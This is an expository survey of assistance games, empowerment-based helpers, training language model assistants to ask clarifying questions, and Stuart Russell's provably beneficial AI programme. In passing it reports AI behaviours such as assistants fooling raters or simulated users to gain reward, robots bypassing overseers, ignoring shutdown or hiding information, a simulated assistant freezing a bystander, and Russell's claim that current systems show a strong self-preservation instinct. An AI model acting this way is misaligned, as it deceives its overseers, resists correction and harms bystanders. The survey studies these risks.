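An assistant can aim for the best result, rather than more options, without reconstructing the objective. *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play* (Isa, Burden and Ratliff, 2026) describes a helper that sees only the other player's actions, not the cost both are trying to minimize. The helper still provably reaches the best joint behaviour under certain conditions.

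The method is to tie the helper's action to the person's. A simple example comes from an earlier paper, *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (Isa, Ratliff and Burden, 2025). The person picks a number h and the machine picks m. Only the person knows the cost, ½h² + ½m², which is lowest when both numbers are 0. Suppose the machine's first guess is h = 0.4 and m = 0.6.

1. The machine holds m at 0.6. She does best with h = 0, so the machine's new guess for h is 0.
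2. The machine follows the rule m = 0.6 + (h − 0.4), so m now moves with her. Her best reply is h = −0.1, which makes m = 0.1. The machine's new guess for m is 0.1.

The next round brings m to 0.05, and the error halves every round after that. When m was fixed, her choice could show the machine only which h she preferred, but once m depends on h, it also shows which m is cheaper.

Isa and colleagues tested this with 80 people, who moved a mouse to keep a circle on a screen as small as possible. The circle's radius was the cost. The machine's guesses converged on the optimum from eight different starting points, and again with 60 more people in versions with more dimensions. But the experimenters chose the cost and displayed it, so the study doesn't show that the method works with people's own goals. A natural next test would use an exoskeleton, whose wearer adjusts her walk to save energy,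 which the machine can't measure directly.

The 2026 theorem covers many more cost functions, provided they are smooth and satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which rules out points where a player could get stuck above the true minimum. According to Isa's 2026 poster, the helper's rules must also let the person move in useful directions. The excess cost then shrinks by at least a constant factor per round, down to a floor set by the noise in the person's behaviour. Isa's method assumes one fixed objective, so the helper would have to search again if it changed, whereas the partner in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* can have a new goal every round.

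### Options that nobody wants

Empowerment measures how many states a person can reach, not how much she values them. Suppose an assistant that maximizes empowerment can open only one of two doors for a woman. One leads to the kitchen and gives her four places to go, or 2 bits of empowerment. The other leads to three storerooms and gives her six places to go, or 2.58 bits. The assistant opens the door to the storerooms even if she is hungry. Du and colleagues saw a similar failure in Lunar Lander. When they made the empowerment bonus too large, the copilot hovered and prevented the player from landing.

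Effective empowerment reduces this problem by counting only what the person actually does, but it still measures influence rather than success. Suppose the woman either tries the door or goes to the desk, with equal probability. Over a single step, her effective empowerment is 1 bit whether the door is open or shut. If it is open, she ends up in the hall or at the desk, and if it is shut, she ends up where she started or at the desk. The measure favours the open door only if it covers more steps and she has more to do in the hall.

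An assistant may also keep open a choice that the person wants to close. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that can take fewer kinds of holiday after having a child. They don't want assistants to discourage people from having children, but nothing in their objective prevents this. The problem is smaller for choices that the person can reverse. If she shuts her bedroom door so she can sleep and can open it again herself, a measure that looks several steps ahead still counts the hall as reachable.

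The main reply to these objections is that inferring the goal can also fail, sometimes with worse results. An assistant that assigns high probability to the wrong goal can block the right one, while one that keeps options open usually leaves the person able to reach it herself. That is a good reason to use empowerment when the list of possible goals is long or probably incomplete. When the list is short and correct, Du and colleagues found that inference works better than empowerment. It succeeded every time on the grid and needed about half as many steps when the person started in the centre.

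Inferring the goal also works better when the person needs the assistant to finish the job. A robot that only preserved options would make Alice's crust and never fill it, because adding apples rules out cherry. Du and colleagues suggest combining the two methods. Such a robot could keep options open while it is unsure of the goal, and pursue the goal once the evidence is strong.

### Bystanders

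An assistant that widens one person's options can narrow someone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on 5 × 5 grids with movable boxes. The assistant helped only the user, either by maximizing her effective empowerment or by inferring her goal. The table shows the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander had less effective empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

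| What the assistant can do | Maximizes empowerment | Infers the goal |
|---|---|---|
| push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| move any box | 31% | 58% |
| move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants blocked the bystander's way, and one left a bystander trapped in a corner because the user's goal never appeared there. The harm is therefore not unique to empowerment, and the most capable assistants caused far more of it when they inferred the user's goal. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze her to stop it. When the empowerment assistant estimated the user's empowerment, it assumed that the bystander moved at random, so it had less reason to stop her.

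They also tried an assistant that maximized the sum of both people's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one raised her empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned significantly less reward. The equal weights were arbitrary, and the method doesn't determine the right ones, as with a robot that adds up Alice's and Bob's payoffs.

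## Language model assistants and clarifying questions

Ellis and colleagues' coding assistant stops writing where the programmer has a real choice to make. It could also ask her what she wants. Language model assistants can ask such questions, but they often guess instead. Treating a conversation as an assistance game shows when asking is better than guessing, and how developers might train a model to ask.

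### A conversation as a game

*AssistanceZero* ends with a sketch of how a conversation with a language model could be treated as an assistance game. The user's and the assistant's messages are the actions, and the state is the conversation so far. θ is the task the user wants done, such as planning a week of nut-free dinners on a budget. The user's first message usually leaves out part of the task. The two take turns until the user ends the conversation, and the reward depends on whether the assistant has completed the task by then.

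The training recipe has four steps:

1. Collect a large set of written task descriptions to serve as the possible values of θ.
2. Prompt a language model to act as a user who wants one of these tasks, possibly after fine-tuning it on real chats.
3. Train the assistant in conversations with this simulated user, without showing it the task.
4. At the end of each conversation, have another language model that can see the task judge whether the assistant completed it.

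For coding, θ can be a set of tests that the program must pass. If the simulated user can't see some of the tests, the assistant has a reason to look for bugs that she would miss. In other conversations, the judge takes the place of the tests. An assistant trained on ratings can gain by fooling the rater, but in this setup fooling the simulated user earns little reward if the task isn't done.

Laidlaw and colleagues left the recipe to future work. Other researchers have since tried all four steps on small models, and some had tried parts of the recipe earlier.

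### When a question is worth asking

Suppose a user asks for a chips recipe, and the assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that she means fries and a 30% chance that she means crisps. The right recipe is worth 1 to her and the wrong one 0. If the assistant answers at once, it should choose fries, which gives her 0.7 on average. If it asks first, she gets 1 minus the inconvenience of the question. Asking is therefore better if that inconvenience is below 0.3.

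M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, state the general rule. The value of a question a is

V(a) = E_o[ max_y E[U(y) | a, o] ] − max_y E[U(y)],

where o is the user's answer, y is anything the assistant could produce, and U(y) is what y is worth to her. The first term is the best the assistant can expect to do after hearing the answer, and the second is the best it can do now. By this rule, asking Alice about house colours is worth nothing when the task is to bake her a pie.

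How much a question is worth depends on the stakes and on how reliable the user's answers are. If a wrong guess loses 1 point, perhaps because the assistant deletes the wrong files, guessing earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average and the question is worth 0.6. If the user in the chips example misreads the question and gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, asking earns 0.9 on average and the question is worth 0.2.

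Questions can also be worth more together than separately. Suppose a request has four equally likely readings, and each yes-or-no question rules out half of those that remain. The first question raises the chance of a right answer from 25% to 50%, and the second raises it to 100%. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and each question subtracts 0.3, asking only the first question lowers the expected score by 0.05, but asking both raises it by 0.15. An assistant that evaluates one question at a time would therefore ask neither.

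### Why ratings of single replies discourage questions

In RLHF, raters usually compare possible next replies to the same conversation. Suppose 100 raters read a request for a chips recipe. Of these, 70 want fries and 30 want crisps, and each gives 1 to a reply that contains the recipe they wanted and 0 to any other. The fries recipe averages 0.7, while the reply "Do you mean fries or crisps?" averages 0 because it contains no recipe. Real raters may be more generous, but the question would have to average more than 0.7 to beat the fries recipe. If the raters instead answered the question and read the next reply before scoring, the question would average 1, minus whatever they deducted for the extra turn.

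Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspected that this is why language models answer ambiguous requests with a guess. They tested the alternative on short factual questions, many of which have several right answers depending on what the person meant. They simulated one user for each answer. The model proposed several clarifying questions, each simulated user replied, and the model then answered. They ranked the clarifying questions by how many users got the answer they expected, and trained the model to prefer the higher-ranked ones.

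The table gives F1 scores, which are high only if a model finds most of the expected answers and adds few wrong ones.

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| answers at once | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| asks, after learning from examples | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| the same, plus a reward model for single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| the same, plus rankings from simulated outcomes | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

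The reward model for single replies was trained on 3.8 million comparisons, yet it hardly helped two of the three models. It is evidently poor at telling useful questions from useless ones. Zhang and colleagues only speculate that RLHF made commercial assistants reluctant to ask questions, and the experiment doesn't establish this.

Asking clarifying questions also improved the answers to questions that people had marked as unambiguous, from 25.4 to 38.3 with Llama 2. Part of this gain may come from the simulated user, which has access to the expected answer and can give hints that a person who doesn't know the answer couldn't. The researchers discarded only the replies that contained the answer itself.

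### Training over several turns

*STaR-GATE* (2024) had a model teach itself to ask questions on open-ended tasks by talking with simulated users who had different personas. The model learned from the conversations that made an ideal final response more likely. Zhang and colleagues tried ranking questions by likelihood in this way, but it worked less well than checking the final answer for all three models.

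*CollabLLM* (2025) simulates how the conversation might continue after a reply and rewards the reply based on how those continuations turn out. On average, this raised task performance by 18.5% over the baselines, and language model judges rated the interaction 46.3% better.

M R and colleagues built a task in which they knew exactly what the user had left out. They started from very detailed descriptions of photographs, split each into separate details, hid 1 to 15 of them, and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request for an image. A simulated user knew the full description but answered only what the assistant asked. At the end, the assistant wrote its own description, and a judge checked it for each hidden detail with questions such as "Is the car red?". The reward was the share of hidden details recovered.

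This reward depends only on the final description, but training on it still teaches the assistant which questions to ask. The values of successive questions add up to the expected reward after the conversation minus the expected reward without any questions. In the example with four readings, the gains of 0.25 and 0.5 add up to 0.75. The expected reward without questions is fixed, so an assistant that maximizes the final reward also maximizes the total value of its questions, provided that it makes good use of the answers.

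When allowed one question per hidden detail, the language model Qwen3-8B recovered 27.7% of the details before training and 78.2% after. With no questions allowed, it recovered 14.8% before and 13.6% after, so the improvement came from better questions.

The trained model was less good at deciding when to stop. When it could choose how many questions to ask, it stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less, depending on the version and the user. Training had always fixed the number of questions, so the model had no practice at choosing it. A second version, trained with simulated users who might quit at any moment, did no better than the first with impatient users.

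### Keeping a list of goals instead

An assistant can also track its uncertainty without extra training. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* replaces the single fixed θ with a set of goals that can grow, shrink and change during the conversation, and calls this an open-universe assistance game. For example, a user may begin with "buy cake ingredients", narrow this to a vanilla cake for 12, and add "no dairy" in answer to a question from the assistant. The reward is the number of current goals the assistant has met.

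The GOOD method ranks the sets of goals that a language model proposes by asking the model which of two sets is more likely, for many pairs. It uses each set's win rate as a rough estimate of its probability. The researchers tested the ranking on 30 multiple-choice questions with five options each. When the list of candidates included the right option, GOOD put it first every time, while a model asked directly for the most likely candidate was right 59% to 63% of the time. Proposing the right goals is harder than ranking them. When a model had to write the candidates itself, GOOD was right 33% of the time, no better than a model that answered the question without any list (37%).

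On whole tasks in grocery shopping, a simulated household and coding, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat assistants given only the conversation or a summary of it, though it cost slightly more. Language models did most of the judging, and people ranked the methods similarly in a small check.

### How often assistants ask

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave three models office tasks with some information missing and a tool for asking the user. In 100 sessions each, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. An agent could finish some of the tasks without the missing information, so the ideal rate is below 100%. The two models that did ask were late, with their first question coming on average 43% and 50% of the way through the task.

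In a second experiment, the researchers disabled the tool and supplied the missing information at set points in the work. On one set of tasks with an unclear goal, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded was 40% with no clarification, 78% with clarification a tenth of the way through, 50% at three tenths and 39% at seven tenths. A question loses value as the assistant does more work that depends on its guess. Information about which data to use kept some value until about halfway, perhaps because agents can find some of it by exploring. There were only 5 to 28 cases for each kind of missing information.

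Coding assistants show the same reluctance to ask. In *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), nearly all models asked fewer questions than the task required. Longer thinking improved their code but didn't make them ask more. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more than most, but many of its questions missed the important ambiguities. *LHAW* (2026) looked only at trials in which agents asked something, and found that GPT-5.2 asked too much in 38% of them, while Gemini models asked too little in 31%.

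Models may be reluctant to ask partly because they have no explicit figure, like 70%, to weigh against the burden of asking. ClarifyGPT approximates such a figure by writing several programs for the same request, and asks a question if they behave differently. *CONTRA* (2026) compares its own method with ClarifyGPT and reports that ClarifyGPT asks many unnecessary questions. Programs can, after all, differ because of a bug as well as an ambiguity in the request. The paper also reports that models left to decide for themselves often miss necessary questions. Its method looks for questions whose answers would change the program's behaviour, and it struck a better balance between asking too much and too little with all four agents tested, including one built on GPT-5.5.

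Newer models have mostly faced a different test. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) based 100 software projects on real jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent first questions a simulated client, then writes the software without further help. The software must pass every test in a hidden set. The agents are instructed to ask questions, so the benchmark measures how well they ask and not how often. GPT-6 Astra completed 67 projects and Claude Opus 5 completed 63. In a separate run, the agents answered questions about what the client wanted. Astra scored 87.5%, so some of its failures probably came after it had understood the request.

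These tests are hidden from the agent, which is not quite what Laidlaw and colleagues proposed. The simulated client knows all the requirements, so the benchmark doesn't show whether an agent will look for faults that its client would never notice.

### How people react to being asked

M R and colleagues also tested their assistant with 76 people. In each of six rounds, a participant tried to recreate a photograph by describing it and then answering up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. Half the rounds used the trained assistant and half the untrained one.

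| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Time | 8.9 minutes | 7.3 minutes |
| Words in the exchange | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

People answered fewer questions and finished sooner with the trained assistant, and their images came out closer to the photograph, although the gains in similarity were small for both assistants. Its questions and their answers were longer, so people read and wrote more in total. Both assistants kept asking questions until the participant stopped them, so the study compares good questions with poor ones and doesn't show whether people would rather answer questions or get an immediate guess. Participants could also look at the photograph throughout, whereas people who ask an assistant for something often haven't decided exactly what they want.

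In a study of *CollabLLM* with 201 people, satisfaction rose by 17.6% and time spent fell by 10.4%. CollabLLM also offers suggestions, so questions may account for only part of these improvements. In software tasks with a simulated user, *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that performance often levelled off or fell as agents asked more questions, while the burden on the user grew.

### Simulated users and real ones

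Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, come closest to applying the whole method to ordinary chat. They gave a simulated user goals taken from real conversations with ChatGPT models, hid the goals from the assistant, and rewarded the assistant with scores from two judges who could see the goals. The assistant started as a 3-billion-parameter model, and only the simulated user varied. One was a language model told to play a user, and another was the same model after fine-tuning on messages people had typed.

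In a study with 283 people, participants preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing model to the untrained assistant 51% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the one trained with the fine-tuned user model 58% of the time. Suh and colleagues suggest that role-playing models are too predictable, while people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. Using a larger role-playing model didn't help, but fine-tuning a larger model did.

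The failure was less visible in automated tests. On a benchmark of real requests scored by language models, the assistant trained with the role-playing user beat the untrained one 55% of the time, a statistically significant margin. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) gives a related warning that simulated users who cooperate too readily can make an assistant look better than it is. M R and colleagues' gains did carry over from a prompted simulator to people, perhaps because people vary less when answering a factual question about a photograph than in an open conversation.

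### Judges and priors

The recipe protects the user from being fooled only if the assistant can't fool the judge. Suh and colleagues warn that an assistant can overfit to the biases of the model that scores it, and they used three different judges for their final tests. Tests that run a program are harder to fool than a model that reads a transcript, but they cover only what someone thought to check.

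*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) removes the separate judge and takes the reward directly from the simulated user. Its assistants did better on the same benchmark with this reward, and training took much less computation. But without a separate judge, an assistant may again be able to get a higher reward by misleading the simulated user.

The formal model also needs a prior over tasks, and there is no agreed prior for everything a person might ask. The value of a question depends on this prior. If the chance that "chips" means crisps is 5% instead of 30%, asking is worth 0.05, and an assistant that assigns a penalty of 0.1 to asking should guess. Zhang and colleagues gave every reading of a question the same weight, so a rare reading counted as much as a common one. With equal weights on fries and crisps, the question about chips would be worth 0.5. Every request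 in the image experiment had something missing, so the experiment did not test how the assistant handles complete requests. Suh and colleagues took their goals from chats between April 2023 and May 2024.

The penalty for asking a question is just as arbitrary. M R and colleagues didn't subtract a penalty from the reward, and Zhang and colleagues used one only to break ties in favour of answering directly.

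### Where the game is actually solved

The request for chips is a complete assistance problem that can be solved exactly, because it has two goals and one possible question. Planners have also solved the small kitchen games, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve games in which one move by the person is enough to reveal her goal. The image task is a well-defined assistance problem too, with a known list of hidden details, a known reward and a simulated user whose behaviour is fixed. Reinforcement learning improves the assistant's response to that user but is not guaranteed to find the best one. Exact inference in GOOD's model is intractable, according to its paper, which claims neither optimality nor convergence.

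In an open-ended chat with a real user, nobody can write down the set of goals, the prior or the reward, so the assistance game is an analogy. It suggests what to train for, and it predicts that assistants will ask too few clarifying questions if their training rewards only the next reply.

As in the Minecraft game, the simulated user in these training methods never adapts to the assistant. M R and colleagues suspect that their participants stopped once they felt they had said enough, and propose simulated users who stay longer when important details are missing. Such a user would respond to the assistant's questions more realistically, but would still follow a fixed rule and would not learn, as people do, which details this assistant needs first.

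## Russell's programme for provably beneficial AI and its influence

Stuart Russell wanted researchers to build AI systems that solve assistance games, and to prove that people would be better off with such systems however capable they became. But for an open-ended chat, the assistance game is only an analogy.

### The objection to fixed objectives

Russell calls the usual way of building AI the standard model, in which people define an objective and the machine pursues it. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he traces this model to a definition of human intelligence that AI researchers also applied to machines. Under that definition, people are intelligent to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives. He argues that applying it to machines was a mistake because people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly, and a more capable machine does more damage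 with a wrong objective. He compares the designer to someone granted three wishes by a genie, who always needs the third to undo the first two.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell takes his example from current technology: the algorithms that choose what people see on social media in order to maximize clicks. Such an algorithm can show people what they already like, but it can also change them so that their clicks become easier to predict. He thinks this may be contributing to political polarization.

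When a designer is unsure of the objective, Russell accepts averaging over the possibilities if the machine can learn nothing more, as with the office-supplies robot once the demonstration is over. Averaging fails when more evidence is available. Suppose a patient is equally likely to value surgery at 10 and drugs at 0, or the reverse, and values a compromise treatment at 6 either way. A machine that maximizes the average chooses the compromise, because surgery and drugs average only 5 each, but a machine that asks first can get 10.

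### The three principles

*Human Compatible* (2019), Russell's book for general readers, proposes three principles to replace the standard model. They are meant to guide developers, not to be built into machines as rules.

1. "The machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences." These preferences cover everything a person might care about, however far in the future. The machine has no interests of its own. In 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, a podcast interview, Russell contrasts this with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the third of which tells a robot to protect its own existence. He considers that law unnecessary, because a robot that benefits people already has a reason to keep itself in working order.
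2. "The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are." Russell wants the machine to give every logically possible preference some probability, even if it is tiny. This is his protection against the kitchen robot's mistake of ruling out hot chocolate in advance.
3. "The ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour." Behaviour includes choices, commands, requests, inaction and the things people have made.

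An assistance game expresses these principles mathematically through a shared reward, a prior over θ and an assistant that learns from the human's actions. Russell's earlier version of the principles, in the slides *AI: The Story So Far*, refers to human "values" instead of preferences. His later work uses "preferences" more precisely, to mean a person's ranking of complete possible futures, including uncertain ones.

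### What "provably beneficial" means

Russell (2017) set out the plan in a few lines of a talk, *Provably Beneficial AI*. Researchers define a formal problem, F, and assume that the robot solves it arbitrarily well. They then try to prove that the human is better off with the robot, and gradually replace the assumptions with more realistic ones. The proof would cover only machines built to solve F.

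One existing result of this form is that a robot that solves an assistance game has non-negative value to the human, under certain assumptions about the robot's prior. Intuitively, the robot can always do nothing, so it acts only when it expects acting to be better for her. The prior must include what she actually wants, and its probabilities must not be systematically wrong.

Suppose a gardening robot believes that 90% of owners want their hedge cut, which is worth 10 to them, and that the other 10% would lose 30. The robot can't ask, so it cuts, because cutting is worth 9 − 3 = 6 on average. If only 60% of owners actually want the hedge cut, cutting is worth 6 − 12 = −6, and owners are on average better off without the robot. Even if the robot's figures are right, one owner in ten loses 30, because the guarantee of benefit covers only the average over the prior.

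Russell also lists the off-switch theorem and the result that an uncertain robot will generally avoid changing things whose value it doesn't know. He cites a 2019 paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues, which starts from the idea that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. An unbroken vase in a busy hallway is therefore evidence that somebody wants it unbroken.

In *Human Compatible*, Russell sketches a much more ambitious theorem. Its premises would describe the machine's components, how they connect to each other and to the world, and how each one learns. Its conclusion would be that, with very high probability, the machine's behaviour is very close in value to the best possible for any machine with the same computing power and physical abilities. This would have to hold however intelligent the components became. A robot that never does anything would not meet this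 standard, although its value is non-negative because it leaves people exactly as well off as before. Russell doesn't ask for perfect behaviour, since computing it is almost certainly infeasible. He also wrote that researchers were a long way from proving any such theorem about really intelligent machines in the real world.

### The centre and the textbook

Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley in 2016, the year the CIRL paper appeared. Two of his co-authors on that paper, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, joined him as principal investigators, as did the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths and computer scientists from Cornell and the University of Michigan. The Open Philanthropy Project recommended a first grant of about $5.6 million over five years, and more than $12 million followed.

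Russell also had an unusually large audience. More than 1,500 universities use *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig. Its first three editions taught the approach he now rejects, as Russell (2019) points out in the talk *Provably Beneficial AI*. In *TI pioneer*, an interviewer for the Estonian broadcaster ERR asked whether he regretted not making safety part of the book's foundations by 2010, and he answered "or even in 1994", the year he gives for the first edition. He said that edition already had an example of a badly chosen objective, an imaginary robot vacuum cleaner, but he had missed the general problem. He presented his argument to the public in the BBC's 2021 Reith Lectures.

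### The strategy of the time

Lawrence Chan joined CHAI as an intern in 2017 and later wrote *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) with Hadfield-Menell and two others. Looking back in 2026, he described a simple version of the strategy that people in the field had in mind. Researchers would collect a large record of human behaviour, perhaps the whole internet, use IRL to infer a reward function representing human values, and then train an AI system by reinforcement learning to maximize it.

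The plan made sense given the technology of the time, when the most impressive systems were game players such as AlphaGo, which could maximize a score but could not predict what people want. OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model, a month after Chan's paper appeared. People knew the plan was naive, and CIRL was an attempt to fix it.

By 2022, the large laboratories had settled on RLHF, which is closer to the naive plan. Chan notes that in RLHF no human acts alongside the system during training, and the method has no explicit representation of uncertainty about what people want. He thinks assistance games were too hard to apply to large models and complicated settings, and led to few useful ideas. He says that hardly anyone in AI safety has built on his paper. When he first submitted it to a conference, reviewers asked what the practical lessons were.

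Chan was involved in the work and had no reason to understate its success, but he exaggerates when he says that people have largely abandoned this kind of theory. The Minecraft assistant and the learning algorithms for players without a shared convention both date from 2025 or 2026. But both are academic projects, and neither is evidence that a laboratory trains its main products this way.

### What lasted

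The programme's vocabulary spread quickly. *The Value Alignment Problem's Problem*, a 2017 post on the international politics blog Duck of Minerva, already used "value alignment problem" as an established term and credited it to Russell. The blogger had just attended a conference on beneficial AI, so the post shows that the term had reached another discipline but not that it was in general use.

The habit of analysing a machine's incentives has lasted longer. After the off-switch paper, other researchers worked out when a robot would bypass an overly strict overseer, when a bug would make it ignore a shutdown order, and when a helpful assistant would hide information. Much of this work found exceptions to the programme's reassuring results. The games were useful to critics because everyone who used them had to state their assumptions.

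The idea that an AI should be uncertain about its goal has had a mixed reception. Some methods for language models, such as GOOD, track this uncertainty explicitly, but a standard reward model gives each answer a single score. Russell told ERR that this kind of training makes chatbots flatter their users and give the answers people expect, even false ones. He still proposes an assistant that is never completely certain of its objective and that looks after everyone's interests, not just its user's.

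### Do the theorems apply to neural networks?

The off-switch theorem and the other theorems describe an agent that maximizes expected reward under its belief about θ. They apply to a trained neural network only if it behaves like such an agent. Chan notes that in the late 2010s few people understood how training could produce a system that pursues something other than the reward it was trained on. For example, a robot trained in homes where the owner always wears an apron might learn to obey whoever is wearing one. It would earn full reward in training but later obey a guest who wore an apron.

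Russell's first reply is that developers should build a different kind of machine. In *If We Succeed* he predicted that within a decade, AI would move from systems trained as one large neural network back to separate components with clear meanings, based on logic and probability. Deep learning would mainly connect these components to raw data such as images. The system's belief about human preferences could then be a component that engineers inspect.

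This has not happened so far. Russell acknowledged to ERR that the whole field now revolves around language models, which he called a fashion like the expert systems of the 1980s. He thinks researchers train networks, which he compares to electrical circuits, because they can improve a network in small steps, whereas a small change to a program usually breaks it. He would like universities to look for programming languages that don't have this weakness.

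His other reply is that engineers use false assumptions all the time. They calculate the forces in a building as if its beams were rigid, and the results are reliable if the real beams bend only slightly. This is a good defence of simplified theorems in general, but engineers know how to measure how much a beam bends. It is much less clear what to measure in a language model, which has no separate component for its prior over goals. The Minecraft assistant is easier to check, because one output of its network predicts the house and its designers can compare that prediction with the plan.

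Russell warns in the book that a correct proof can fail in practice if one of its assumptions is false. Cryptographers have proved codes secure that attackers later got around by using physical side effects the proofs left out. Theorems about AI usually treat the machine's program as separate from the world it acts on, but a real program is stored on hardware that the machine might be able to alter.

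Other critics doubted that the problem would arise. In his *Nature* review of the book, David Leslie questioned whether a machine would count as intelligent if it suffocated humanity to make the oceans less acidic, as in one of Russell's examples. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued in the *New York Times* that general intelligence can't exist without common sense and social values. Russell's argument assumes only a highly competent machine and people who can't specify their preferences perfectly. The theorems can't settle this disagreement, because they concern a machine that already has the right aim.

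### Russell and the centre in 2026

The Center for Human-Compatible AI now covers much more than assistance games. It invited about 250 researchers, practitioners and policymakers to its tenth annual workshop, held in June 2026 at Asilomar in California. The call for posters listed "provably beneficial AI" as one of several topics, including the safety of language models and AI governance (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2026).

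In 2022 Russell wrote that general-purpose AI was not close and would need conceptual breakthroughs. At a 2026 summit in India he said it was one to four years away, according to Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive*. If the later estimate is right, there is little time to make the theorems' assumptions realistic.

Russell now talks more about regulation than about assistance games. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed slowing the development of the most advanced AI. Russell responded in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy* that slowing down was not enough, and compared it to driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He wants developers to have to show that a system has the necessary safety properties before releasing it, as manufacturers of aircraft and medicines must. Such a requirement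 would address a weakness he admitted in 2022, when he doubted that anyone could stop a malicious person from deploying a badly designed system.

Russell's view of the off switch has also changed in emphasis. Under the 2016 theorem, a robot has a reason to let people switch it off. He told NDTV, in *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*, that current systems have a very strong self-preservation instinct, known from observation and to some extent from measurement. He described to ERR a cryptographic stop code that a dangerous model could not crack, disable or delete when it copied itself. For models that anyone can download and modify, he wants manufacturers to build permanent safety locks into the chips. These measures are meant to work whatever the machine's objective is. He says a universal off switch for AI agents would be technically difficult to build.

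## What the games assume about people

The theorems behind Russell's programme apply to real people only as far as people resemble the humans in the games. The table compares what the ten kinds of game assume about the person.

| Game | Hidden from the assistant | Who acts | Human model | What the researchers computed | Tests with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office supplies | value of a paperclip | person, then robot | rational, teaches | two policies, each the best response to the other | only in related tile games |
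| Kitchen | recipe | both, every round | rational or noisy, takes the robot into account | jointly optimal pair | pilot with 12 people |
| Robot arm | target object | person steers, robot adds movement | steers towards her goal | approximate best response | 10, 22 and 26 people |
| Off switch | value of the plan | robot proposes, person decides | rational or error-prone | best response | none |
| Incomplete list of goals | weights on features | person orders, robot obeys or not | noisily rational | best response to a wrong model | only with a related robot arm |
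| Pie | filling | robot bakes, Alice answers | fixed policy | best response | none |
| Several people | each person's payoffs | people demonstrate, robot acts | each maximizes her own payoff | when honesty pays | none |
| Minecraft | house plan | both build | learned from recordings, plus search | approximate best response | 16 people |
| Widening options | goal, which the assistant never infers | both | varies | neither: the assistant maximizes influence | 20 players, 18 programmers |
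| Conversation | user's task | both, in turns | language model playing a user | approximate best response | 76, 201 and 283 people |

In all ten games, the person knows what she wants from the start, and in nearly all of them her goal stays the same. The assistant relies on a model of how her goal leads to her actions, except in the work on empowerment. A single number measures how well things went for her. Critics have challenged all four assumptions. The games often also assume that the list of goals is complete and that the person sees everything that matters. The robot vacuum and the file-deletion game showed what happens when either assumption is false.

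The games differ most in whether the person adapts to the assistant. She adapts in the office-supplies and kitchen games, where the researchers also assume she teaches, as people in the tile experiments did when they had a reason to. Apart from the kitchen pilot, the table's tests with people used assistants that treat the person as part of the environment. In most of these tests, the experimenter also gave participants the goal, such as a blueprint or photograph, so they couldn't be unsure of what they wanted.

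### People who are still finding out what they want

Someone arranging a new desk may not know which layout suits her until she has tried several. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies how a robot can help a person who is still learning her own preferences. Its model has several slot machines, each of which pays 1 or 0 with its own fixed probability. In every round the person asks for a machine, the robot pulls that one or a different one, and she sees what it pays. The robot sees her requests but never the payouts.

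If the person already knows the best slot machine and only occasionally makes a mistake, the robot can play the machine she has requested most often. On average, it will then make only a finite number of mistakes, however long the game lasts. No robot can guarantee this when the person is still learning, because even a player who sees every payout loses an amount, compared with always playing the best machine, that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds, and the robot sees less than that player.

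A robot that wrongly assumes a person knows what she likes can keep her in a bad habit. Suppose a woman's usual coffee pleases her half the time. A new tea would please her 80% of the time, but the one cup she has tried was bad. If she always orders whatever has pleased her most often so far, she will never order the tea again, and a robot that serves her most frequent order will keep bringing coffee. A robot that knows she is still learning could bring her the tea occasionally. If the next two cups are good, the tea will have pleased her two times out of three, and she will start to ask for it.

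Chan and colleagues proved that a similar strategy works for anyone who asks most often for the option with the best average so far. The robot keeps trying every option, but less and less often, and otherwise picks the one the person has requested most. The average loss per round then approaches zero.

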